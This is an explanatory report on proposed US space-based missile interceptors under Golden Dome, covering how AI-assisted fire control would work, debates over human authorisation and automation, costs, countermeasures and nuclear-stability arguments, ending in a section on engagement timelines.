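# Autonomous space-based interceptors and AI fire control: reliability, human authorisation and nuclear stability

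## What a space-based interceptor is and what its fire control decides

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that carries a rocket and a homing vehicle and destroys a missile by colliding with it. No country has an operational one. The idea goes back to President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, which led to Brilliant Pebbles, a design for a swarm of small self-guiding interceptors that the United States never deployed. President Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025, when he ordered the national missile defence now called Golden Dome. Companies are building prototypes, and the Space Force plans a demonstration in 2028.

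An interceptor has only a few minutes to hit a missile while the missile's engines are still burning, so software must do much of the work leading up to the shot. This work is called fire control, and it uses sensors, software and procedures to turn a detection into a decision to fire a given interceptor at a given target.

### One launch, from ignition to collision

When an intercontinental ballistic missile leaves its silo, an infrared sensor on a satellite can detect its hot exhaust against the Earth, at the latest once the missile has climbed above thick cloud. A single image shows only a bright point. Software combines successive images into a track, a running estimate of the missile's position and velocity. A second satellite at a different angle greatly improves this estimate, because one camera measures direction well but distance badly.

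The software uses the track to predict where the missile will be over the next few minutes. It then searches the constellation for an interceptor that could reach some point on that path at the same moment as the missile. Such a pairing of interceptor and meeting point is a firing solution. If the order to fire follows, the interceptor's rocket sends the homing vehicle towards the predicted point. The vehicle needs fresh data on the way because the prediction keeps changing as the missile accelerates and drops its stages. In the last seconds, the vehicle steers by its own sensor, using small thrusters that push it sideways. It also has to shift its aim from the bright plume to the much dimmer missile body ahead of the plume. The vehicle carries no explosive and damages the missile by colliding with it at several kilometres per second.

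Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes the same sequence and calls the interceptor "essentially a big bullet". The comparison is fair for the final moment, but an interceptor, unlike a bullet, corrects its course.

### Why defenders want the boost phase

The boost phase is the first part of a missile's flight, while its rocket motors burn. For an intercontinental missile, it lasts roughly three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for about twenty minutes in the midcourse phase. In the very short terminal phase, it re-enters the atmosphere and falls on its target.

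Boost attracts defenders for two reasons. The burning missile is a large, bright object that infrared sensors can hardly miss, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys, so one hit removes everything the missile carries. (A hit does not always destroy the warhead, which may simply fall short, somewhere along the flight path.)

Midcourse gives the defender far more time but makes warheads much harder to identify. Space has no air to slow a light balloon decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the two follow the same path at the same speed. The attacker can also put a warhead inside a balloon. The defender must then tell them apart by small differences in temperature, shape or motion, or else fire interceptors at everything. The United States already has ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California that work in this phase, and decoys have always been a problem for them.

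Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Reveals $3.2B in Space-Based Interceptor Awards for Golden Dome* describes two Space Force solicitations for orbital interceptors, covering interception in boost and in midcourse. The service also wants to engage hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from their rocket and then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. During boost, the target is easy to see, but fire control has little time to decide whether to engage. There is more time in midcourse, though the sensors may not provide enough information for that decision.

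### The satellite, and why there must be so many

An interceptor satellite has three main parts. The carrier keeps the weapon working in orbit for years, using solar power, radio links, attitude control and small thrusters to hold its place. A rocket attached to the carrier can quickly change the weapon's speed by several kilometres per second. The homing vehicle sits on top and has a sensor, a computer and sideways thrusters. Voyager Technologies, a member of a team led by the defence company Anduril, has bought firms that make radiation-hardened electronics, electric propulsion and solid-fuel rockets. According to Scientific American, Voyager sees them as a fit for Golden Dome.

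Much of the system lies outside the interceptor. Other satellites do the first detection and most of the tracking, and data links carry the results. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* lists four subjects on which the Space Force asked industry for ideas in 2025: interceptors for use above the atmosphere, interceptors for use inside it, common ground equipment, and fire control. The Space Force thus treats fire control as a separate product. Fire control software could run on the ground, on the satellites or on both.

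A defender needs many interceptors because a satellite in low orbit covers more than 400 km every minute and cannot wait above a launch site. At any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away to intercept a launch, over an ocean or another continent, so the defender has to buy enough that one or two are always passing within reach.

A rough calculation shows how steep the requirement is. Suppose N interceptors cover the globe evenly, and each can reach targets within a distance r in the time available. The average number in reach of any one point is then the area that one interceptor covers, divided by the area of the Earth, times N:

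average in reach ≈ N × r² / (4R²)

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in Scientific American that continuous coverage of every point on Earth, with an average of two interceptors in reach, would take about 1,900 interceptors. With those figures, the formula gives an r of a little over 400 km. On average, only one interceptor in 950 is in position when the missile rises. Because r is squared in the formula, halving the reach quadruples the number of interceptors needed. Reach is roughly speed multiplied by flying time, so every second of delay before the interceptor departs shortens its reach and increases the number needed.

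Real constellations are not evenly spread, and planners can choose orbits that favour the latitudes they worry about, so the formula gives only an order of magnitude. Harrison's figure also covers one missile at a time. Scientific American also reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal programmes for Congress, arrived at around 7,800 satellites for ten intercontinental missiles launched nearly at once. That is four times Harrison's constellation for ten times the missiles, so the two analyses must differ in their assumptions about reach, coverage or shots per target, and neither is a check on the other. Neither constellation would stop a large Russian or Chinese strike.

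### What fire control decides

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a group that studies space security, describes the task in Scientific American as identifying that something has launched, recognising it as a threat, and deciding whether to try to intercept it. The task can be divided further into five decisions.

1. Is this a launch? A sensor that looks for heat also sees sunlight glinting off clouds, large fires and explosions. Motion over several looks usually settles the matter, at the cost of the time those looks take.
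2. Is it an attack? A rocket carrying a satellite to orbit and a missile on a test flight both burn brightly and climb. What separates them from an attack is partly physical (the launch site, the direction, the type of rocket) and partly a matter of knowledge and intent: whether the country gave notice of a test, or whether a war is under way.
3. Where is it going? While the motors burn, the missile has no fixed impact point. Near the end of the burn, ten seconds more or less can move the point of impact by thousands of kilometres. An early answer is a wide region, which narrows as the time to act runs out.
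4. Which interceptor takes it? With one missile and two interceptors in range this is easy. With a salvo, the software has to share out a few interceptors among many targets and decide whether to send a second one after the first or keep it for a missile that may still come.
5. Fire or hold? This decision draws on all the others, and on a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs Golden Dome, adds another step to the chain, which is to assess whether the shot worked, Defense Daily reported in August 2026. In a boost-phase engagement, there may be no time left to act on that assessment.

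The five decisions differ in kind. The fourth is a long calculation that must be done quickly, which computers do better than people. The second may depend on facts that no sensor on the satellite can observe. A mistake on either of the first two can cause a wrongful engagement, meaning an interceptor fired at something that was not an attacking missile.

### Automation, machine learning and human control

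Automation means that a machine carries out a step without a person. It doesn't require AI, though public discussion of Golden Dome often treats the two as the same thing. An automated system can work entirely by fixed rules. An engineer might write that a point of heat counts as a launch if it exceeds a set brightness in four out of five observations and rises faster than a set rate. Even if the rule is a bad one, anyone can read it, argue about the thresholds and work out in advance what the system will do with a given input.

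In machine learning, the criterion comes from examples. Engineers collect data such as infrared recordings and simulations of launches and other events, and an algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the software sorts the examples well. The software can pick up patterns too faint or complex for anyone to write down. That also means nobody can read the criterion from the finished software, and it is hard to predict how it will behave on an input unlike its examples.

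How the software reaches its answer does not determine what it may do with that answer. A system built wholly from fixed rules could fire without human approval, while a learned classifier could be limited to changing the colour of a dot on an officer's screen. Three terms describe the human role.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. If nobody approves, nothing fires.

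With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the engagement goes ahead, so the arrangement is useful only if the person has enough time to notice a mistake and intervene.

Advance authorisation is permission, given before an attack, for the system to fire by itself under stated conditions. A commander might grant it for a particular week, region or kind of launch. A human still makes a judgement, but does so beforehand and about a class of cases rather than a particular missile. Advance authorisation can be combined with a human on the loop, and in practice the two may be hard to tell apart.

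### Golden Dome's interceptors up to December 2026

The order Trump signed on 27 January 2025 gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to submit an architecture that included plans for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" (Federal Register, 2025). It called for defence against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", whereas earlier official policy had been to stay ahead of rogue states and of accidental or unauthorised launches.

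Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, then awarded contracts in late 2025 and early 2026. Its *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* reports 20 agreements with twelve companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, and a plan to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. It names eleven of the companies, and Air & Space Forces Magazine identifies the twelfth as SpaceX. The agreements are flexible and fall outside the usual procurement rules, and the competition pays prizes to firms that meet set milestones.

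Guetlein described four gates to reporters in August 2026, according to Defense Daily. At the first, companies settle a design and test components. At the second, they build something that can go into space. They then prove that it works there at the third, and as part of Golden Dome at the fourth. The Pentagon will decide on production only after that. Guetlein said the first gate had just closed and all the competitors looked set to continue, but he had not yet seen the results.

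That was too optimistic, if later reporting is right. On 30 November Bloomberg News reported that officials had cut several firms for poor performance at the first milestone, which covered early software and propulsion and is evidently the same gate. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* names SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems as the firms that left the group developing software to control the armed satellites. Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace left another group, which is building the equipment to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX is still competing for the hardware work. The account rests on unnamed sources, as El Financiero's Spanish version, *Musk se queda fuera de la ‘Cúpula Dorada’* (2026), makes clear, and the Pentagon did not immediately comment. Even so, the apparent failure of three software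 firms at the first of the four gates is the most telling public evidence so far about the interceptors' control software.

The Space Force plans to demonstrate Golden Dome's orbital interceptors in flight in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that the programme had reached "flight-ready hardware", according to a stock-market page, Asianet Newsable's *RKLB, ASTS, SPCX, RDW Stocks Set For A Boost*, which gives no details of the hardware.

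It is unclear whether any of this will lead to a deployed weapon. In April 2026 Guetlein told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon would not produce orbital boost-phase interceptors unless they proved "affordable and scalable", because it had other options. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reasonably treats this as a change of tone from the executive order. The magazine also found that the $1.39 billion the Pentagon requested for "space-based interceptors" in fiscal 2027 would go to a communications network.

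The interceptor demonstration and the first stage of Golden Dome are separate milestones, though both fall in 2028. Guetlein said in September that the first stage would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", with the full system to follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing ground-based interceptors in Alaska with some additions, in which case it would not need to include a working orbital layer.

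The software that connects Golden Dome's parts is further along than the interceptors. A consortium of nine companies is guiding development of the command-and-control network, and the first large tests took place by August 2026, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the system had "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported her remark and noted that specifics were hard to obtain. Outsiders can learn very little from her remark without knowing the number of targets, the criteria for passing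 or the failures.

### Cost and the unsettled 2027 budget

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion. CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and Scientific American reports that space-based interceptors account for 60 percent of that, or about $720 billion. Harrison has calculated that the total could reach $3.6 trillion. According to Defense Daily, Guetlein responded that CBO's estimate did not reflect "what we're building". He may well be right, since CBO had to assume a design, but the programme has not published its own design for comparison. Guetlein also says he may not buy space-based interceptors, the largest item in CBO's estimate.

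Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $17.5 billion, $17.1 billion of it through a new reconciliation bill. Appropriators in both chambers objected. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the House committee called the general approach "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate's bill instead offered $9.4 billion in ordinary appropriations. Senate appropriators also want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

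The dispute had not ended by early December 2026. A stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December with no new money for Golden Dome, and the White House had asked for $5 billion in the next stopgap (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*). Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end. The White House's request pointed to a further stopgap until 31 March, which would leave the decision to the incoming Democratic majorities (Akin, 2026, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*). Guetlein had warned in August that the funding uncertainty put the whole effort at risk, but Holmes said in November that it was not a concern for the programme because its 2026 money was already under contract.

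### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

When Space Systems Command announced the contracts, it declined to give further information, citing operational security. The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's architecture, the number of interceptors it has in mind, or each company's results at the first gate. There is also no public account of who would authorise an interceptor to fire.

The largest unknown for this report is how much of the fire control uses machine learning. Space Systems Command wrote that the interceptors and existing defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". Guetlein said in August that the programme uses AI "primarily" to combine data from many kinds of sensor. He then said that the whole chain, from interpreting the data to choosing a weapon and closing the fire-control loop, needs a good deal of AI. He also wants operators to be able to set the degree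 of automation. Neither defined AI, which in defence contracting can cover anything from a neural network to decades-old tracking and scheduling methods.

It is reasonable to infer that learned software will help to combine and sort sensor data, because Guetlein came close to saying so and such software is best at this kind of work. Outsiders can only guess whether it will also judge that a launch is an attack or choose when to fire. The contractors may not have decided either, since they have passed a test of components but still have to produce the designs that must work in orbit.

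## Four views on automatic interception from orbit

No design has been published, so the public argument is about what sort of fire control the United States should want. Programme officials and contractors want software to take over much of the decision to fire, and in some conditions all of it. Another group accepts that but wants the government to write and rehearse the rules first, and to buy the decision software as a separate product. The remaining critics oppose orbital interceptors altogether. Some think Russia or China could defeat the interceptors however good the software was, and others think the interceptors would make nuclear war more likely even if they worked.

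### Automate, because people are too slow

Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an attendee at a closed Pentagon event in Huntsville, Alabama. The attendee said that planners now had to think about dozens or hundreds of missiles from Russia or China instead of about a dozen from North Korea or Iran, and that AI could sort through them much faster than a person. Officials at the event showed a slide on an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" but did not explain what it would mean in practice.

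An officer with two minutes to approve a hundred shots one at a time would have just over a second for each. She could approve them in batches, but the software would already have chosen which interceptor takes which missile, and she would have no time to check the plan. Extra officers would not help much, because the choices depend on one another, since an interceptor sent after one missile is no longer available for the next.

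Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, proposed at a public symposium in Huntsville "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop' for fire control". The software would recommend interceptions, and the crew needed to act on them would shrink from a dozen people to "two men in a can". "The human is the weak point in the loop," said his colleague Patrick Biltgen, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). He added that some scenarios might need a "full auto mode", provided that engineers had properly verified and validated it. Neither man was neutral, because their company was about to compete for interceptor contracts.

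Officers in the programme want much the same. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, called for an automated network that could respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Defense Daily reported that Guetlein's adjustable setting would run "from none to fully automated".

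Some officials favour automation for reasons other than speed. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* reports that Holmes, the deputy director, said more autonomy would cut staffing and therefore running costs. GovCon Wire (2025) reported that Major General Francisco Lozano, who buys missiles for the Army, also wants AI-powered fire control to save manpower. Saving staff is a reasonable argument for automating the routine work, but a weak one for removing the final approval, which takes only one person.

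The case for automatic fire also depends on what the interceptor hits. A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, so the usual objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, has less force here. Navies already have ship defences that can fire at incoming missiles without separate approval for each shot. A writer for War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, cites them as a case in which having a human in the loop can be worse than having none. The precedent is imperfect because they fire at something flying towards the ship, whereas an orbital interceptor would fire at a rocket that is often still above the country that launched it. Some rockets also carry crews, so the point about unmanned targets holds only if the software has correctly distinguished a missile from a space launch.

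The last step concerns the risk of holding fire. If the missile is real, a city may be lost. Supporters of the shield think such an attack is plausible. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters describes an enemy that is losing a conventional war and fires a few low-yield nuclear weapons at the American homeland, hoping to frighten Washington into a settlement without provoking all-out retaliation. He argues that a defence able to destroy at least a hundred missiles would close off that option, because the attacker would have to fire more than a hundred to be confident of success, and an attack that large would almost certainly bring the massive response it wanted to avoid. A speaker in *Golden Dome One Year In*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, imagined a smaller attack, a single "rogue shot" from China to test American resolve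 before an invasion of Taiwan.

The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* adds that cheaper launches, better sensors and AI have made a comprehensive shield much more feasible than it was in the 1980s. It also cites a Defense Intelligence Agency projection that North Korea will have fifty intercontinental missiles by 2035. The paper argues that the defence need not be perfect, as long as an attacker cannot be confident of success.

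These arguments support having a shield, but they don't show that it should fire by itself. People are far too slow to respond when hundreds of missiles rise at once, but the attacks that Peters most expects a shield to deter are much smaller. With a single missile, the number of targets isn't a problem, so the case for automatic fire rests entirely on the shortage of time.

Supporters also say that the shield would give leaders more time. Guetlein told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Golden Dome would "expand decision space", and a panellist at a Reagan Foundation event spoke of giving the president "more time and more options". That can be true even if interception is automatic. The president would no longer decide whether to fire the interceptor, but would have more time to decide whether to retaliate, since the warhead might never arrive.

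### Automate, but settle the rules beforehand

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, call Golden Dome "the right program" and agree that a large attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot. Writing as industry insiders, they complain that the Pentagon is buying sensors and weapons while neglecting what connects them.

Gopalaswamy and Dant begin with three recent failures. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base saw them but could not establish what they were for, and nobody had the authority to act. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a post in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired at it. Meanwhile, American warships in the Red Sea were shooting down hundreds of drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen,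 using interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets. Detection had worked in all three cases. Gopalaswamy and Dant attribute the later failures to authority at Langley, discrimination at Tower 22 and assignment in the Red Sea.

They expect the same difficulties in orbit, where events would move far faster, and they do not think that an adjustable level of automation resolves them. Someone still has to specify who decides that the threat has grown and which engagements the system must refuse. An enemy might also learn what makes the Americans raise the level of automation. They propose writing the rules before a crisis and rehearsing them until they work reliably. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have practised them on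 thousands of real launches.

The Israeli model gives more reason for confidence about speed than about mistakes. A false siren sends people to shelters for a while, whereas a mistaken interception from orbit would destroy another country's rocket. Israel has also been able to learn from thousands of launches, and nobody has comparable experience with interceptors in orbit.

The proposal about procurement is more original. More than 2,400 companies have qualified for the Missile Defense Agency's SHIELD contract, which has a ceiling of $151 billion, but qualifying only lets them compete for work that the agency has yet to define. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the government "has not yet bought the decision". They looked through the awards for a rule connecting sensor to shooter, a model for rehearsing it and a test for proving it, and found none of them.

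That claim is a little too strong, because firms are already working on the interceptors' control software. But that software would run only one constellation, while the layer they have in mind would choose among all of Golden Dome's weapons.

Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to specify this software layer as a component with open interfaces. The government would publish the format in which the software receives tracks and sends orders, so that any company could write a version and the Pentagon could swap one for another. A vendor-neutral integrator would then make everyone else's hardware work together. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that a single company in charge of the layer would be a "single point of failure" and have leverage over the government.

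Buying the fire-control software separately would also make testing easier, though how much easier depends on how the Pentagon writes the contract. Evaluators could run rival versions on the same recorded launches and compare the results without waiting for an interceptor to fly. Integration contractors have an interest in the idea because they would get the extra work, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

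Another article in the same online magazine, The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, asks what investigators could find out after such a system had acted. Its worry is that ordinary logs record what the software did and seldom what it weighed. The article calls for three records:

1. what the system observed, and how confident it was;
2. which options it had, and how it scored each of them;
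3. which version of the model was running at the time.

If an interceptor destroyed a rocket carrying a weather satellite, the first record would help investigators tell whether the system had decided badly or had been given bad data. The second would show whether holding fire had scored almost as well as shooting. The third matters because engineers retrain models and adjust thresholds, so the version tested a month later may behave differently. According to the article, an explanation written afterwards by a second AI model would not be an adequate substitute, because it gives "a plausible account rather than a true one".

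The article argues that the Pentagon could put this into its contracts now by scoring bidders on it and requiring them to demonstrate it before delivery. It also recommends a named authority who can order or override such decisions and who answers for them. Because the article covers the many systems in which software allocates scarce resources at high speed, not only interceptors, it also proposes peacetime agreements on which users of commercial satellites get priority in an emergency.

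According to the article, none of this needs new research, which is probably true of the records themselves. But a neural network's scores don't explain why it rated one classification above another. Investigators could establish that the software rated a weather satellite's launcher as 97% likely to be a missile without knowing which feature of the launcher caused the error.

Support for a limited use of AI also comes from outside this circle. In *The AI Challenge* (2025), the defence market research firm Forecast International proposes using AI as a set of modules in a larger system that does not rely solely on their outputs, and leaving tasks such as trajectory calculation to other methods. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues on legal and policy grounds that the Pentagon should judge AI by how far humans keep control of the whole process, rather than by whether a person is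 in or on the loop. By that standard, a well-made rule could count as human control even if nobody acted at the time of the interception.

Gopalaswamy and Dant are closer to Biltgen than they first appear, since he too made full automation conditional on testing. They differ from him in wanting the rules, and the means of rehearsing them, in place before the Pentagon fields any interceptors. They also praise the programme's compressed three-year schedule, which may be incompatible with that condition.

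### Do not build it, because an opponent can defeat it

Some critics think the quality of the software hardly matters. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Stein, Lewis and Lair modelled constellations against North Korean, Chinese and Russian missiles. They concluded that orbital interceptors would be expensive, brittle and easy to get around.

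1. An interceptor can catch a boosting missile only in the interval between its own departure and the moment the missile's motors stop.
2. The attacker decides how long the motors burn.
3. A faster-burning missile costs the attacker a little payload and costs the defender a great many satellites. With a 100-second burn, even a handful of North Korean missiles would call for over 5,000 interceptors.
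4. An attacker can also use up the interceptors, or destroy them, before the main attack.
5. Better software saves seconds at the defender's end, and the attacker can take them back by building a faster missile.

The figures for the third step are old. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a solid-fuel missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only 5% heavier than an ordinary one. A report to one of the early commissions on Reagan's programme estimated that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than 20%. Both estimates are for hypothetical missiles, but real designs have also moved towards shorter burns. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds, and its successor, the Topol-M, reportedly burns for much less, a change intended to complicate missile defence.

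Stein and colleagues conclude that the United States should not build the system, and much of their technical support comes from two studies. An American Physical Society study group judged in 2003 that interceptors much faster than 5 km/s were highly aspirational because of their weight. In 2026 the physicist David Wright examined Booz Allen's proposal for "Brilliant Swarms", 2,000 interceptors of 40 to 80 kg each, and found them far too light for the job.

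They also list countermeasures other than fast missiles. Most intercontinental missiles carry several warheads on one "bus", which releases them one by one after the motors stop. In 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small bus, so that a hit after separation destroys only one warhead. An attacker could also launch from silos first to use up the nearest interceptors, then launch mobile missiles through the resulting gap. Stein and his colleagues concede that carefully chosen orbits can counter this tactic, and they doubt that dimming a missile's exhaust would fool modern sensors.

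In one of their examples, fast automation makes the defence easier to exploit. China could regularly launch research rockets whose boosters look, in infrared, like the first stage of its DF-31 missile. A system designed to fire within seconds would be more likely to mistake them for missiles, and the United States would use up an interceptor on each cheap rocket. A person who had watched the same launch site for a month might well hold fire.

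The interceptors are also targets, because they pass over hostile territory in predictable orbits. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles for about one-fortieth of what the interceptors cost. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. Both countries also appear to have lasers that can blind sensors in orbit.

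Some of the model's results are more favourable to the defender. Stein and his colleagues estimate that a constellation with two shots at each of Russia's new Sarmat missiles would cost only about $4 billion to set up. But they assume that interceptors cost $1.3 million each, which they call a best case, and they allow hits so late that most of the warheads would already be on their way.

Some supporters of missile defence also doubt boost-phase interception. Mike Griffin, a former NASA administrator and Pentagon research chief, has worked on missile defence since the 1980s and supports Trump's order. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space*, an online discussion in March 2025, he said that an orbital interceptor almost never has a shot at an intercontinental missile while its engines are burning, and put the chance at about 1% or less. Lisa Porter,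 another guest, added, "This is physics. This is not engineering." Griffin would use orbital interceptors in midcourse instead, although he thinks the defender's ability to tell warheads from decoys has hardly improved.

If Griffin's 1% is the share of interceptors within reach at a given moment, it is less pessimistic than Harrison's estimate of one in 950. The obstacle would then be the cost of a very large constellation, and Porter's claim would be too strong. Griffin may have meant something stricter. His judgement carries weight either way, because he would presumably prefer a different answer.

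Supporters of the shield can accept nearly all of this. Peters wants a defence that spoils a limited attack, not one that stops everything Russia has, and a limited attack by definition leaves most of the attacker's missiles and countermeasures unused. So the dispute is partly about whether a shield is still worth having if an opponent could beat it with effort. The answer depends heavily on how much effort that would take, and on whether the opponent fits countermeasures to a few special missiles or to every missile in its force.

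### Do not build it, because it would make nuclear war more likely

Another objection grows stronger as the interceptors improve. Nuclear powers deter one another through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A defence too limited to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. A government that fears this has reason to build more missiles, prepare attacks on the satellites, or, in a crisis, fire before it loses the chance. The argument holds even if the United States has no plan for a first strike, as long as its rivals cannot rule one out.

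Stein and colleagues make a similar case. They regard some responses, such as building more or faster missiles, as fairly benign for stability. They worry more about constant laser attacks on sensors, anti-satellite weapons, mines in orbit, and nuclear weapons stationed in space. Senior American officials have said that Russia has an active programme to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit. Tom Nichols, writing in The Atlantic and quoted by Defense One, called Golden Dome an expensive system that "could destabilize nuclear deterrence".

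In a 1986 book, the Soviet scientists Yevgeni Velikhov, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin described an "asymmetric response" to Reagan's programme. It would combine weapons against the shield with the "buildup, modification, and diversification of strategic offensive nuclear forces". Senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly said later that they would do the same, and called it the "Andropov solution", after the Soviet leader. These remarks are too old to show what either government intends now, but they show that planners in both countries had a response ready long before Golden Dome, and that it did not involve building a shield of their own.

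Automation adds its own risk, because a mistaken shot at a satellite launcher could look like the start of a war, and the other side would have only minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered it. *Decisions without deciders*, which favours automation, acknowledges that when software cues the interceptors, a rival must judge American intent from a process that The Space Review calls "hard to reconstruct even from the inside".

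Critics of autonomous weapons in general doubt that a supervisor would catch such a mistake. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* points out that the "loop" includes all the sensors, data and code in the system, and argues that no single person can understand and oversee all of it, "let alone to meaningfully intervene". The essay is not about missile defence, but its argument applies more strongly there because the supervisor would have so little time.

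Supporters and opponents both expect the shield to create doubt. Biltgen welcomed that, saying that if an adversary faces enough ambiguity about whether its attack will succeed, "then they can't attack you". Guetlein also told senators that each new capability "increases doubt" in an attacker's mind. But a Russian planner who is unsure whether an attack would get through would also be unsure whether retaliation would. Supporters expect that doubt to deter an attack, while opponents expect it to lead a government to arm further or shoot sooner.

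Stein, Lewis and Lair believe that an opponent could defeat the interceptors and that deploying them would still be dangerous. Rivals plan years ahead, against what a system might become, and if one responds by putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, that weapon is just as dangerous even if it later turns out to have been unnecessary. People can hold either claim without the other. Griffin thinks boost-phase interception from orbit is not worth the money but does not object to orbital interceptors as such. Someone else might be alarmed because the engineering impresses them. A run of successful flight tests would weaken the case that the interceptors cannot work, but it would also give Russia and China more reason to fear them.

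The table sets out what each position needs to be true.

| Position | Time | Software's judgement | Proof | Human authority | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate, because people are too slow | People cannot approve shots quickly enough | It tells attacks from other launches at least as well as a crew could | Tests can show this before anyone relies on it | A supervisor, or permission given beforehand, is enough | Doubt about success makes rivals hold back |
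| Automate, but settle the rules beforehand | The same, at least in a large attack | It is reliable in the cases the rules cover and recognises the ones they do not | Rehearsals and audit records bring faults to light in time | Officials can decide hard cases in advance and answer for the results | The shield deters rivals more than it provokes them |
| Do not build it, because an opponent can defeat it | Attackers can shorten the burn more cheaply than defenders can make up the lost time | Even faultless judgement would not save the system | Success against test targets says little about an opponent who adapts | No particular claim | No particular claim |
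| Do not build it, because it would make nuclear war more likely | No particular claim, though haste adds to the danger | Rivals would fear the shield even if it made no mistakes | American test results would not reassure them | Human approval of each shot would not remove the fear | Rivals respond by arming, attacking satellites or firing early |

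## How many seconds a human decision costs

The case for letting an interceptor fire by itself is that time is short, and physicists have calculated fairly exactly how short. Their figures can also be used to estimate the effect of waiting for a human decision. While an officer decides, the interceptor stays in orbit and the missile keeps climbing. A designer can make up for the lost seconds with a faster interceptor, which weighs more, or with more interceptors, so that one is always closer.

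### The clock for a three-minute missile

*Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) gives the clearest timeline. The target is a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 km whose motors burn for 180 seconds. Current Russian and American solid-fuel missiles burn for about that long, and analysts believe Chinese ones do too.

| Seconds after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missile leaves the ground |
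| 30 | Satellites can reliably detect it, at an altitude of about 7 km |
| 45 | The defence has its first firing solution |
| 75 | The interceptor departs, if the rules allow 30 seconds for a decision |
| 175 | Last useful moment for a collision |
| 180 | The motors stop |

Cloud accounts for most of the first 30 seconds, and tracking takes the next 15. The interceptor has to hit the missile at least five seconds before its motors stop, because a missile gains speed very quickly at the end of its burn. If its thrust ended only four seconds early, it could still fly about 8,000 km, enough to reach the north-western United States from North Korea. Protecting Alaska would mean stopping it about 12 seconds early.

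An interceptor that leaves at the first firing solution has 130 seconds to fly. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision reduces this to 100 seconds. The release time, measured from the missile's launch to the interceptor's departure, rises from 45 seconds to 75.

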